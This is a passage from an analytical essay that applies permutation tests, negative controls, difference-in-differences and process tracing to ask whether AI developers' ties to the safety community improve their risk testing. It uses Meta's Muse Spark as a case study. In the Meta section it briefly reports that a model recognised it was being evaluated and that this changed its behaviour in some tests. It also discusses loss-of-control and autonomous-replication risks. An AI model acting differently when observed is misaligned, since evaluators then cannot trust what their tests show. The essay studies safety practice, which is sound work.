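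The test also leaves out companies with no framework to score. Counting Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba as zeros would lower the weakly tied average to 11.8 percent and widen the gap to 17.2 points. Three of the 455 possible groups (0.7 percent) would then score as high as the real one.

The result looks weaker when the scores are split by subject. For risk treatment, which covers safeguards and security, only 2 of the 220 groups do as well as the strongly tied three. The count is 3 for identifying risks, 8 for analysing them and 19 (8.6 percent of the groups) for governance, where Google DeepMind scores only 12 percent. Most of the overall result comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Among the other ten companies, Google DeepMind ranks third, behind G42 and Meta.

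A small p-value makes chance a poor explanation for the gap, but it doesn't favor ties over any other explanation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also the first three companies to publish frameworks, so the same test could be used to argue that an early start produces a better framework, and it would give the same 1.4 percent.

### Matching on country and release mode

One way to address the other explanations is to compare the strongly tied developers only with similar companies. In the Future of Life Institute's index, xAI is the only weakly tied developer that hosts its best models, which is too little overlap to match companies by release mode. SaferAI's list adds Microsoft and Amazon. Like the strongly tied developers, all three have American owners and mostly keep their flagship models closed.

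Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18 percent and xAI scored 16, an average of 17.3. The gap falls from 13.2 points to 11.7, so country and release mode seem to account for little of it.

Six companies can form 20 groups of three. The strongly tied developers hold the top three places, so no other group scores as high, and the p-value is 1 in 20, or 5 percent. This design could not produce a lower p-value even if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each scored 90 percent and the other companies 5 percent. An analyst with no prior view about the direction of the effect would also have to count the group of the three lowest scorers, which would raise the p-value to 2 in 20.

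Matching developers more closely raises the lowest possible p-value. If the analyst paired each of the three strongly tied developers with its nearest counterpart and swapped labels only within pairs, there would be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 arrangements, and the lowest possible p-value would be 12.5 percent. Without pairing, a p-value below 1 percent would require at least five developers on each side, which allows 252 arrangements, but there aren't ten American developers with mostly closed flagship models and a published framework.

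Replacing one developer can also change the result. The comparison excludes Meta because the framework SaferAI scored dates from when Meta released its best models openly. An analyst who used Meta instead of xAI, on the grounds that Meta later closed its flagship model, would get a gap of 10 points and a p-value of 2 in 20, because Meta's score of 21 percent is higher than Google DeepMind's 20.

A larger gap wouldn't solve the main problem with so few cases, which is that many characteristics divide six companies in the same way. If each company has a one-half chance of having some yes-or-no trait unrelated to safety, the chance that the trait exactly separates the three strongly tied companies from the other three, in either direction, is 2/64, or 1 in 32. Among a hundred such traits, we should expect about three to fit the scores as well as ties do. Real traits make the problem worse because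 many of them occur together. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, had huge businesses before they built frontier models, while Anthropic and OpenAI began as AI laboratories.

A regression can't separate the explanations either. With six companies, an equation that includes ties and four other characteristics will usually fit every score perfectly, whether or not any of the five affects the scores. Practices could also spread between the comparison companies and the others, narrowing the gap, because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic.

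### Current harms as a negative control

A negative control outcome is one that the supposed cause should not affect but that the suspected confounders would. If people who get a flu vaccine die less often than others before the flu season starts, the vaccine can't be the reason, and the vaccinated group was probably healthier to begin with. For AI developers, the equivalent is a kind of safety work that a developer's ties to the safety community should not affect.

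The Future of Life Institute grades companies on "current harms", which covers benchmark results, watermarking, privacy, safety incidents and military use. Since the safety community concentrates on catastrophic risk, its influence should appear mainly in the grades for risk assessment. The group averages for summer 2026 are:

| Area | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | The other six | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
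| Risk assessment | 2.30 | 0.33 | 1.97 |
| Current harms | 2.23 | 0.80 | 1.43 |

The strongly tied developers are well ahead in both areas. The simplest explanation is that they are better-run companies, with more money, stronger engineers or managers who pay more attention to safety of every kind. Such a company would test its models more thoroughly even without ties to the safety community. If this general quality raises both grades equally and ties affect only risk assessment, then ties account for the difference between the two gaps, which is 0.53 points before rounding, or about a quarter of the 1.97-point gap in risk assessment.

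General quality needn't raise both grades equally, though. If it matters k times as much for risk assessment as for current harms, then

effect of ties = 1.97 − k × 1.43

The effect is zero when k is about 1.37, so general quality would explain the whole gap if it had about 37% more influence on risk assessment than on current harms. The value of k cannot be determined from the grades.

The published letter grades add some error because the institute appears to round scores down. xAI's overall score of 0.65 became an F, although a D− is worth 0.7, so an F can represent a score of up to about 0.7. Four of the six weakly tied developers have an F for risk assessment, while two have an F for current harms. If every F counted as 0.6 points, the difference between the gaps would fall from 0.53 to 0.33.

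Current harms is also an imperfect control because ties may affect it. The evidence for it includes benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, which measure qualities such as honesty under pressure. A researcher who joins a developer from the safety community could well improve those results. Subtracting the gap in current harms would then remove part of the effect of ties, and the remaining 0.53 would be an underestimate of that effect.

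Grades for current harms also reflect factors that have little to do with testing. One indicator measures whether a developer stops users from removing safeguards by retraining a model, which is hard for any developer that releases weights. Reviewers marked Meta down over children's safety, a problem that comes largely from running social networks, and cited a $375 million jury finding. Chinese developers face binding rules on content, which may help explain why Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C−, the highest grade among weakly tied developers.

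Removing the Chinese companies shows how much the control depends on such details. The Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 edition, which rated eight companies, allows the same calculation for an earlier date:

| Comparison | Gap in risk assessment | Gap in current harms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025, all eight companies | 1.71 | 1.02 | 0.69 |
| Winter 2025, without Chinese companies | 1.77 | 1.35 | 0.42 |
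| Summer 2026, all nine companies | 1.97 | 1.43 | 0.53 |
| Summer 2026, without Chinese companies | 1.63 | 2.00 | −0.37 |

In the last row, the strongly tied developers lead by more on current harms than on risk assessment. Changes in the summer edition are a more likely reason for this than ties. That edition added Mistral, which got an F in both areas, and introduced the indicators on incidents and military use. If ties were the reason, they would have to reduce testing, which is hard to believe.

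The control still makes it hard to attribute all 1.97 points to ties, but it can't measure how many of them are due to ties. A better control would depend on a company's money and care but not interest the safety community. It could be how quickly a developer fixes ordinary software bugs, or how well its products work for blind users.

### Meta before and after 2026

Following one company over time controls for anything about it that stays fixed, such as its home country. Meta is the best candidate because it changed so much between the two editions of the index, which cover evidence up to 8 November 2025 and 3 June 2026.

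On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new laboratory, and replaced its safety framework. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) explains that the new framework applies to both open and closed models and adds loss of control to the risks the company assesses. Meta also promised to publish reports on its tests.

The first of these, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, runs to more than 150 pages. Meta tested the model for chemical and biological risks, hacking and loss of control. It concluded that without safeguards Muse Spark probably reached the "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons, and that the safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, found that Muse Spark recognised that it was being evaluated more often than any model Apollo had examined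 before. Meta then looked at 20 evaluations and found signs that this awareness had changed the model's behaviour in three, none of which tested dangerous capabilities.

Meta rose from sixth place in the winter index to fourth in the summer, but it made less progress than the change in rank suggests. Most of the companies around it had lower scores in the summer, so Meta's winter score of 1.10 would also have put it fourth.

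The difference-in-differences method takes such general movements into account. It compares Meta's change with the change at companies that didn't go through the same events:

effect = (Meta after − Meta before) − (others after − others before)

| | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba (average) | 1.07 | 0.72 | −0.36 |
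| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (average) | 2.35 | 2.32 | −0.04 |

Meta gained 0.58 points (0.22 + 0.36) relative to the other weakly tied developers and 0.26 points relative to the strongly tied ones. It was the only one of the eight companies whose score rose. If chance alone decided which company came out on top, it would be Meta one time in eight.

These estimates are valid only if Meta would have moved in parallel with the comparison companies had nothing special happened to it. The previous half-year gives reason to doubt this, because between summer and winter 2025 Meta gained 0.04 points while xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek gained an average of 0.36. Applied to that period, the same method gives an "effect" of −0.32, although the new framework and reports did not yet exist. An error of that size is more than half of the 0.58 estimate, so the estimate is not very strong evidence of a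 real effect.

The review panel and the survey responses also changed between editions. Two reviewers left the panel and one joined, which matters little if it affected every company equally, since the subtraction removes it. But Meta answered the institute's survey for the summer edition and not the winter one, while xAI did the reverse. Some of Meta's gain may come from giving the reviewers more information, and some of the comparison group's loss may come from xAI giving them less.

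The grades for separate areas are more informative. Meta's risk assessment grade rose from a D to a D+, a gain of 0.3 points, while the other weakly tied developers lost 0.9 on average. Its current harms grade fell from a D+ to a D−, a loss of 0.6, while the other developers' grades barely moved. A general improvement in how Meta was run should have raised both grades. The improvement seems specific to the testing of severe risks, although the new indicators and the children's safety case may have hidden some progress on current harms.

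### Why Meta's change has no single explanation

Suppose that Meta's testing really did improve by about half a point relative to other developers. Ties to the safety community could be the cause, but much else was changing at the company:

| Change at Meta | Date | How it could have raised Meta's grade |
|---|---|---|
| A new laboratory with its own safety team | From June 2025 | The team knew how to test and wanted to |
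| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | It required a framework and a summary of risk assessments |
| A model close to the frontier | 8 April 2026 | There was more danger to find |
| Closed weights | 8 April 2026 | Safeguards became worth testing |
| Answers to the survey | Spring 2026 | Reviewers learned about existing practices |

Only the staff explanation involves ties to the safety community. According to The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 under Alexandr Wang. The names of the laboratory's safety teams appear on the test reports. However, some members may have moved from elsewhere in Meta, and a new employee counts as a tie only if they came from the safety community.

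SB 53 can explain why Meta published a framework and some account of its tests. It is a weaker explanation for a report of more than 150 pages, because the law requires only a summary. The law would also have affected xAI and the strongly tied developers, but comparing Meta with them may not cancel out its effect. The strongly tied developers already did most of what the law requires, so it could have changed Meta's practices much more than theirs.

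The frontier explanation is also plausible. The Next Web reports that Muse Spark came fourth on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index with a score of 52, against 57 for the two leading models. Three months later, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) recorded an increase from 65.4 to 92.9 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Meta had rated the first version's hacking risk as moderate or lower even without safeguards, but it could not rule out high risk for the new version. A company whose models are becoming dangerous this quickly has a reason to test them regardless of who works there.

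Of the rival explanations, only the founder's beliefs seem not to have changed much. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg writes that AI's challenges deserve serious attention but is surprised that so many developers talk of doom. The essay dates from about 10 August, when *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* (Mion, 2026) covered it, four months after the new framework. He would probably have written something different if he had become much more frightened. Wang may have brought different beliefs, but they arrived with the new laboratory, so their effects can't be separated from the laboratory's.

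The institute itself may have influenced Meta. In December 2025 it advised Meta to answer the survey, publish more substantial results with its models and be more cautious about releasing weights. Six months later Meta had done all three, though it also had commercial reasons to close its weights.

More careful statistics can't divide the credit among these explanations. Write the change in Meta's score, relative to the other weakly tied developers, as

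0.58 = staff + law + frontier + closed weights + survey

The equation has five unknowns, so staff could account for all 0.58 points, or for none if the law added 0.30 and the survey 0.28. Every factor was weak or absent in the winter edition and present in the summer one, so comparing the two editions can't distinguish these explanations. Evidence from more companies would help only if different companies experienced different combinations of the same changes.

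### Events that could separate the explanations

To isolate one factor, an analyst needs an event that changes it and leaves the others unchanged. Meta's release of the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026 came close to this. The laboratory and the Californian law were the same as in the spring. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Act's exemption for open models doesn't cover frontier models, so European law didn't become more lenient either. If closed weights had been the main reason for Meta's tests, the company should have tested the open model much less.

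Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) suggests that Meta continued its safety work. Meta gave the model extra safety training, evaluated it under its renamed framework, and put detailed results in a model card, but had not published the full evaluation report by the day of release. Meta could also reuse tests from its closed Muse Spark models, so continuing took less work than starting from nothing. And it no longer depended on this model to compete, because it had introduced *Muse Wonder*, a stronger closed model, three days earlier. The October release is modest evidence against the closed-weights explanation and little evidence for or against the others.

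The most useful event for studying ties would be safety staff leaving Meta for reasons unrelated to its testing, such as illness, a family move or a visa problem. The law, the weights and the company's distance from the frontier would stay the same. An analyst could then compare the tests on Meta's next model with those on its last, and subtract the change over the same period at developers that lost no safety staff. If testing became less thorough, the staff had probably made a difference to it. If it stayed the same, either they had made no difference or they had left behind routines that worked without them, which would be a lasting effect of the tie.

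The reason for leaving is essential because researchers who leave a company often disagree with it, and more of them will leave when it has decided to cut back its tests. The departures from xAI in early 2026 don't qualify as a natural experiment, because former employees connected them with the company's attitude to safety. Departures for a job at a rival are also doubtful, since people may be more willing to accept an offer when their work has lost support.

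An evaluator's closure could serve the same purpose. Apollo Research tested recent models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. If Apollo lost its funding for reasons unrelated to these developers, all three would lose a tie to the safety community, while other developers would not. Similarly, a court ruling that suspended SB 53 would change the law while developers' staff stayed the same.

Thorough testing should also burden a company, for example by delaying a release. In September 2026 Meta held back the strongest reasoning mode of Muse Spark 1.3 until it had finished more safety tests, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). Such a delay is better evidence of real testing than a framework is. If Meta lost several safety researchers and then stopped delaying releases for tests even as its models grew stronger, the staff explanation would become much more convincing.

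If one of eight companies lost its safety staff, it would have a one in eight chance of showing the largest fall in testing even if the staff made no difference. Similar events at other developers could strengthen the evidence. If three companies lost safety staff at different times for unrelated reasons, and each then showed the largest fall of the eight, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1/8 × 1/8 × 1/8, or 1 in 512.

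## Documentary traces of influence

Useful staff departures or court rulings may not happen for years, but process tracing needs only one case and no control group. The researcher looks within that case for evidence that one explanation predicts and rival explanations don't, such as a draft, a job history or a borrowed phrase.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named the main kinds of evidence in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), and David Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) made them widely known. An explanation must pass a hoop test to survive. For example, a murder suspect must have been in town that day, but so were thousands of other people, so passing the test proves little. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation. Someone holding a smoking gun just after the shot is probably the killer,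 but most killers get rid of the gun, so failing to find one does little to clear a suspect.

Bayes' rule puts numbers on this:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the explanation is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a safety organisation influenced a company's framework. The hoop test is whether the two were in contact before publication. The smoking gun is a phrase peculiar to the organisation that also appears in the framework. With invented probabilities:

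| Evidence | Chance if there was influence | Chance if there was none | Probability of influence if found | Probability of influence if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier contact (hoop) | 98% | 50% | 33% | 1% |
| Distinctive phrase (smoking gun) | 30% | 1% | 88% | 15% |

Finding the phrase gives a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.01 = 30, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into 7.5 to 1, a probability of 88 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1 percent chance of the phrase appearing anyway. If that chance were 10 percent, because lawyers or regulators also use the phrase, the ratio would be 3 and the probability only 43 percent.

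### Who helped with the drafting

SaferAI's help with G42's framework is nearly conclusive evidence of influence, because SaferAI disclosed it even though the disclosure gave readers a reason to distrust its scores.

One clue to what SaferAI may have contributed to the framework is the management committee on risk, for which G42 scored highly and only two of the other eleven companies scored above zero. Even if SaferAI's help made such a committee certain, the likelihood ratio for its influence would be at most 1/(2/11) = 5.5. The mention of a role resembling an executive risk officer is a weaker clue, because G42, Cohere and Microsoft all got 25 percent for it in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

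METR's part in drafting is harder to trace, because a company can use its sample frameworks without contacting METR. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, with placeholders for a real one to fill in. METR released it into the public domain, so companies don't have to credit METR when they use it.

METR's template fails a hoop test as an explanation for the first twelve frameworks. METR last updated it in August 2025 and links to an older version from April, but the twelfth framework appeared in February. The template could have influenced only later texts, such as xAI's revisions or DeepSeek's policy.

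Even there, a resemblance may be weak evidence of influence. The template names four main risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. METR took them from the EU's Code of Practice, so a developer that lists the same four may never have seen the template.

The thresholds in METR's template would be better evidence, because METR added them and the Code doesn't prescribe them. A model crosses one threshold when it can complete realistic machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, succeeding half the time. Another applies to a model that could sabotage safety-critical work inside the company that built it. If a developer's framework had the same eight-hour threshold, it would probably have come from METR.

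### Who wrote Meta's evaluation reports

Meta credits its 2026 evaluation reports to teams but also names contacts. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (June 2026) lists Nathaniel Li and Summer Yue, while the July report on Muse Spark 1.1 lists only Li.

Both names also appear on an earlier paper from the safety community, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024), which introduced a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. The paper lists Li, its joint first author, at the Center for AI Safety and the University of California, Berkeley, and Yue at Scale AI. Its two senior advisers were Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI and now Meta's chief AI officer. Meta's Nathaniel Li is almost certainly the same person, since Yue and Wang are also on the paper.

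Other staff seem to have taken similar routes. The Org, a business directory and so a weak source, lists Zifan Wang, another author of the paper, as having moved from the Center for AI Safety to Scale AI and then to Meta. Felix Binder's MATS profile says he studied AI introspection with Owain Evans, a safety researcher. Binder says that some of his work appears in the first Muse Spark safety report.

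At least some of the people behind Meta's reports came from the safety community, so they count as ties to it. Their influence is less clear. Alexandr Wang may simply have brought people he had worked with, and the name of a report's contact doesn't show who chose the tests. Meta had run uplift studies by July 2024, about a year before Wang's laboratory existed, so the laboratory's staff can't be the reason Meta began testing.

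Members of Meta's new team may be the reason the company began testing for loss of control. Its February 2025 framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and Meta added loss of control in April 2026, after the team had arrived. But the EU's Code also names that risk, and California's law counts a model that evades its developer's control as a catastrophic risk. Either the team or these rules could explain the addition, so it is weak evidence for one over the other.

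### Where the tests came from

The origins of Meta's tests are easier to establish. In the Muse Spark 1.1 report, Meta lists eleven results for chemical and biological capability. Eight come from tests that SecureBio or the Center for AI Safety helped build, including tests of practical virology and of designing genetic material that evades screening. Another comes from a test Meta built with outside experts, and the last two come from a public set of biology research tasks.

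By contrast, Meta credits none of its six hacking results to either organisation, and one of the tests comes from Irregular, a commercial security company. The safety community's tests have reached Meta most clearly in biology. A developer can assemble a respectable set of hacking tests from universities and security firms, which may be one reason Moonshot's only documented test was of hacking.

At least two of Meta's four capability tests for loss of control come from Google DeepMind, so Meta also borrowed from a competitor with strong ties to the safety community. Another test came from outside that community, if the community is defined narrowly. University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* describes PropensityBench, which the university's researchers developed with Scale AI and Meta used on the first Muse Spark.

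A developer that uses the safety community's tests has probably had contact with its work, but may not have tested its model thoroughly. The WMDP benchmark's 4,157 multiple-choice questions cost more than $200,000 to develop, but anyone can use them. Li and colleagues caution that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. The biology questions have also become too easy to show differences between models. Muse Spark 1.1 answered 89.0 percent correctly, and the rival models that Meta tested scored between 86.8 and 90.4 percent. Experts scored about 60 percent on a subset.

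The traces from staff and from tests also overlap. Li is the contact for Meta's report and helped create one of the benchmarks used in it, so Meta may have chosen that benchmark because it had hired him. An analyst who treated the two facts as independent and multiplied their likelihood ratios would count some of the same evidence twice.

Such testing has spread to newer companies. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers the first open-weight model from an American developer that never signed the Seoul commitments. The report has separate sections on biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offence. Two commercial evaluators, Irregular and the security startup Gray Swan, tested the model before release. Because both are commercial, the section on loss of control is a likelier sign of the community's influence than their involvement, though Reflection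 could have taken the topic from the law or from other companies' reports.

### Risks that are distinctive of the community

Loss of control is more distinctive of the community than weapons or hacking, and so is autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and obtains the resources to keep running. METR listed the risks in all twelve frameworks in December 2025:

| Risks covered | Strongly tied developers | Others |
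|---|---|---|
| Loss of control or misalignment, by name | Google DeepMind | Naver, xAI |
| Autonomous replication, by name | None | Magic |
| Advanced autonomy | None | Microsoft |
| Only weapons and cyberattacks | None | Meta, G42 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon don't belong in any of these rows because, besides weapons and hacking, they cover only the automation of AI research. Cohere and NVIDIA add harms such as discrimination.

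Two weakly tied companies, xAI and Naver, name loss of control, while METR's list doesn't show it as a separate risk for Anthropic or OpenAI. If such concerns had reached companies mainly through direct ties, the strongly tied developers should name them most often. But xAI had an adviser from the safety community, and Naver may have picked up the concern at the Seoul summit, which took place less than a month before it published its framework. G42 names none of these concerns, despite SaferAI's help.

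Magic's wording is stronger evidence of influence than its choice of topic. The company calls the risk "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" and abbreviates it to ARA, as METR's researchers had done in a 2023 paper. Magic is unlikely to have invented the same name and abbreviation independently. But ministers at the Seoul summit used the phrase in their joint statement six weeks before Magic published, so the company may have picked it up without reading METR's work. Either way, the term came from the safety community.

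Naming a risk is also much easier than preparing for it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" across the industry and that most companies described open research directions instead.

### Copied wording and its direction

It is tempting to assume that safety ideas always pass from strongly tied developers to weakly tied ones. Two frameworks from 2025 contradict that. On 3 February, Meta published four criteria that a risk had to meet before its framework would cover it. On 15 April, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set out five criteria for the risks it would track most closely:

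| Criterion | Meta, February | OpenAI, April |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is a causal pathway to the outcome, with a scenario that testers can simulate | There is a causal pathway to severe harm |
| Measurable | No separate criterion | Tests can closely track the potential for harm |
| Scale | "Catastrophic" | "Severe" |
| Net new | Nobody can cause the outcome now at that scale, by that actor or for that cost, with existing tools | The same, but "existing tools" means those available without frontier AI, for example in 2021 |
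| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the effects at once, or no feasible remedy exists | The same |

Both companies use the same last two labels, and under the final one both describe harm that is "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". They are very unlikely to have arrived at that phrase by chance, but the matching words alone can't rule out that both copied a common source.

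OpenAI says in a footnote that Meta's framework informed the criteria "in part", which shows that the influence ran from Meta to OpenAI. Meta changed its framework without notice by late March, but all four criteria were already in the original. They appear in AGORA's archived copy, which predates the change because it still covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, wording that Meta later removed.

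An earlier published source for the "instantaneous or irremediable" requirement seems unlikely. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who had already analysed OpenAI's 2023 framework, credits Meta with proposing it first. A private source is possible, since both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum and may have discussed drafts there. That might explain where Meta got the idea, but OpenAI would still have drawn on Meta's version.

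So wording passed from Meta, a borderline case of a weakly tied developer, to OpenAI, a strongly tied one. OpenAI also improved the wording by not counting frontier AI among existing tools. Under Meta's version, a danger might stop being "net new" as soon as a competitor's model could cause it. Influence also passed between strongly tied developers, since OpenAI notes that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy.

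The borrowed criteria may have narrowed what OpenAI tests. Its 2023 framework tracked persuasion, meaning a model's power to change people's beliefs, but the 2025 version dropped it. The only technical reason Mowshowitz could find in the new rules was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He objects that persuasion could become irreversible, because the people persuaded wouldn't want to reverse it.

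If he is right about the reason, the safety community's influence had the odd effect of helping to remove persuasion from OpenAI's list of dangers. Meta wrote its framework to keep a promise made at Seoul, and OpenAI then took the rule from that framework. But OpenAI may have decided to drop persuasion first and then adopted criteria that fitted the decision. The published texts can't show whether the decision or the criteria came first.

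### What drafts and interviews could add

Public documents are more likely to record influence that somebody had a reason to display. OpenAI credited Meta in a footnote, but a phone call in which an adviser talks a chief executive out of a release may leave no record. An analyst who counts traces will therefore overrate organisations that publish templates and benchmarks and underrate those that work through private conversations.

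Even a perfect trace can't show what testing a developer would have done with weak ties, the potential outcome Y(0). It only helps explain how the developer arrived at Y(1), the testing it did with the ties it had. SaferAI helped G42, but G42 might otherwise have hired a consultancy and published something similar. Meta used SecureBio's biology tests, but it could easily have paid for its own. A small developer might have gone without such tests, so the same trace can mean a larger effect at a poorer company.

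Internal records could narrow the gap. G42's last draft before SaferAI saw it would come closest to showing what the company would have written alone. A draft of OpenAI's framework from before 3 February 2025 would provide a hoop test of Meta's influence. If persuasion had already been removed from that draft, Meta's published criteria can't have been the cause. A Meta test plan from before June 2025 would show whether the company already planned to cover loss of control before Wang's team arrived.

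Interviews could cover conversations that left no documents. The most useful questions are about what the company would have done without the evaluator: what tests it had planned before they met, who opposed the change, and what else the budget would have paid for. Memory and self-interest will bias the answers. A nonprofit that depends on donations has reason to exaggerate its influence, and a company has reason to present its testing as its own idea. Researchers should interview both sides separately and check their accounts against dated messages.

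Companies seldom release internal documents voluntarily, but a court can compel them to. Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI might produce the slides for his planned safety presentation and messages about it. These could show which tests he wanted and what the company's leaders thought of them.
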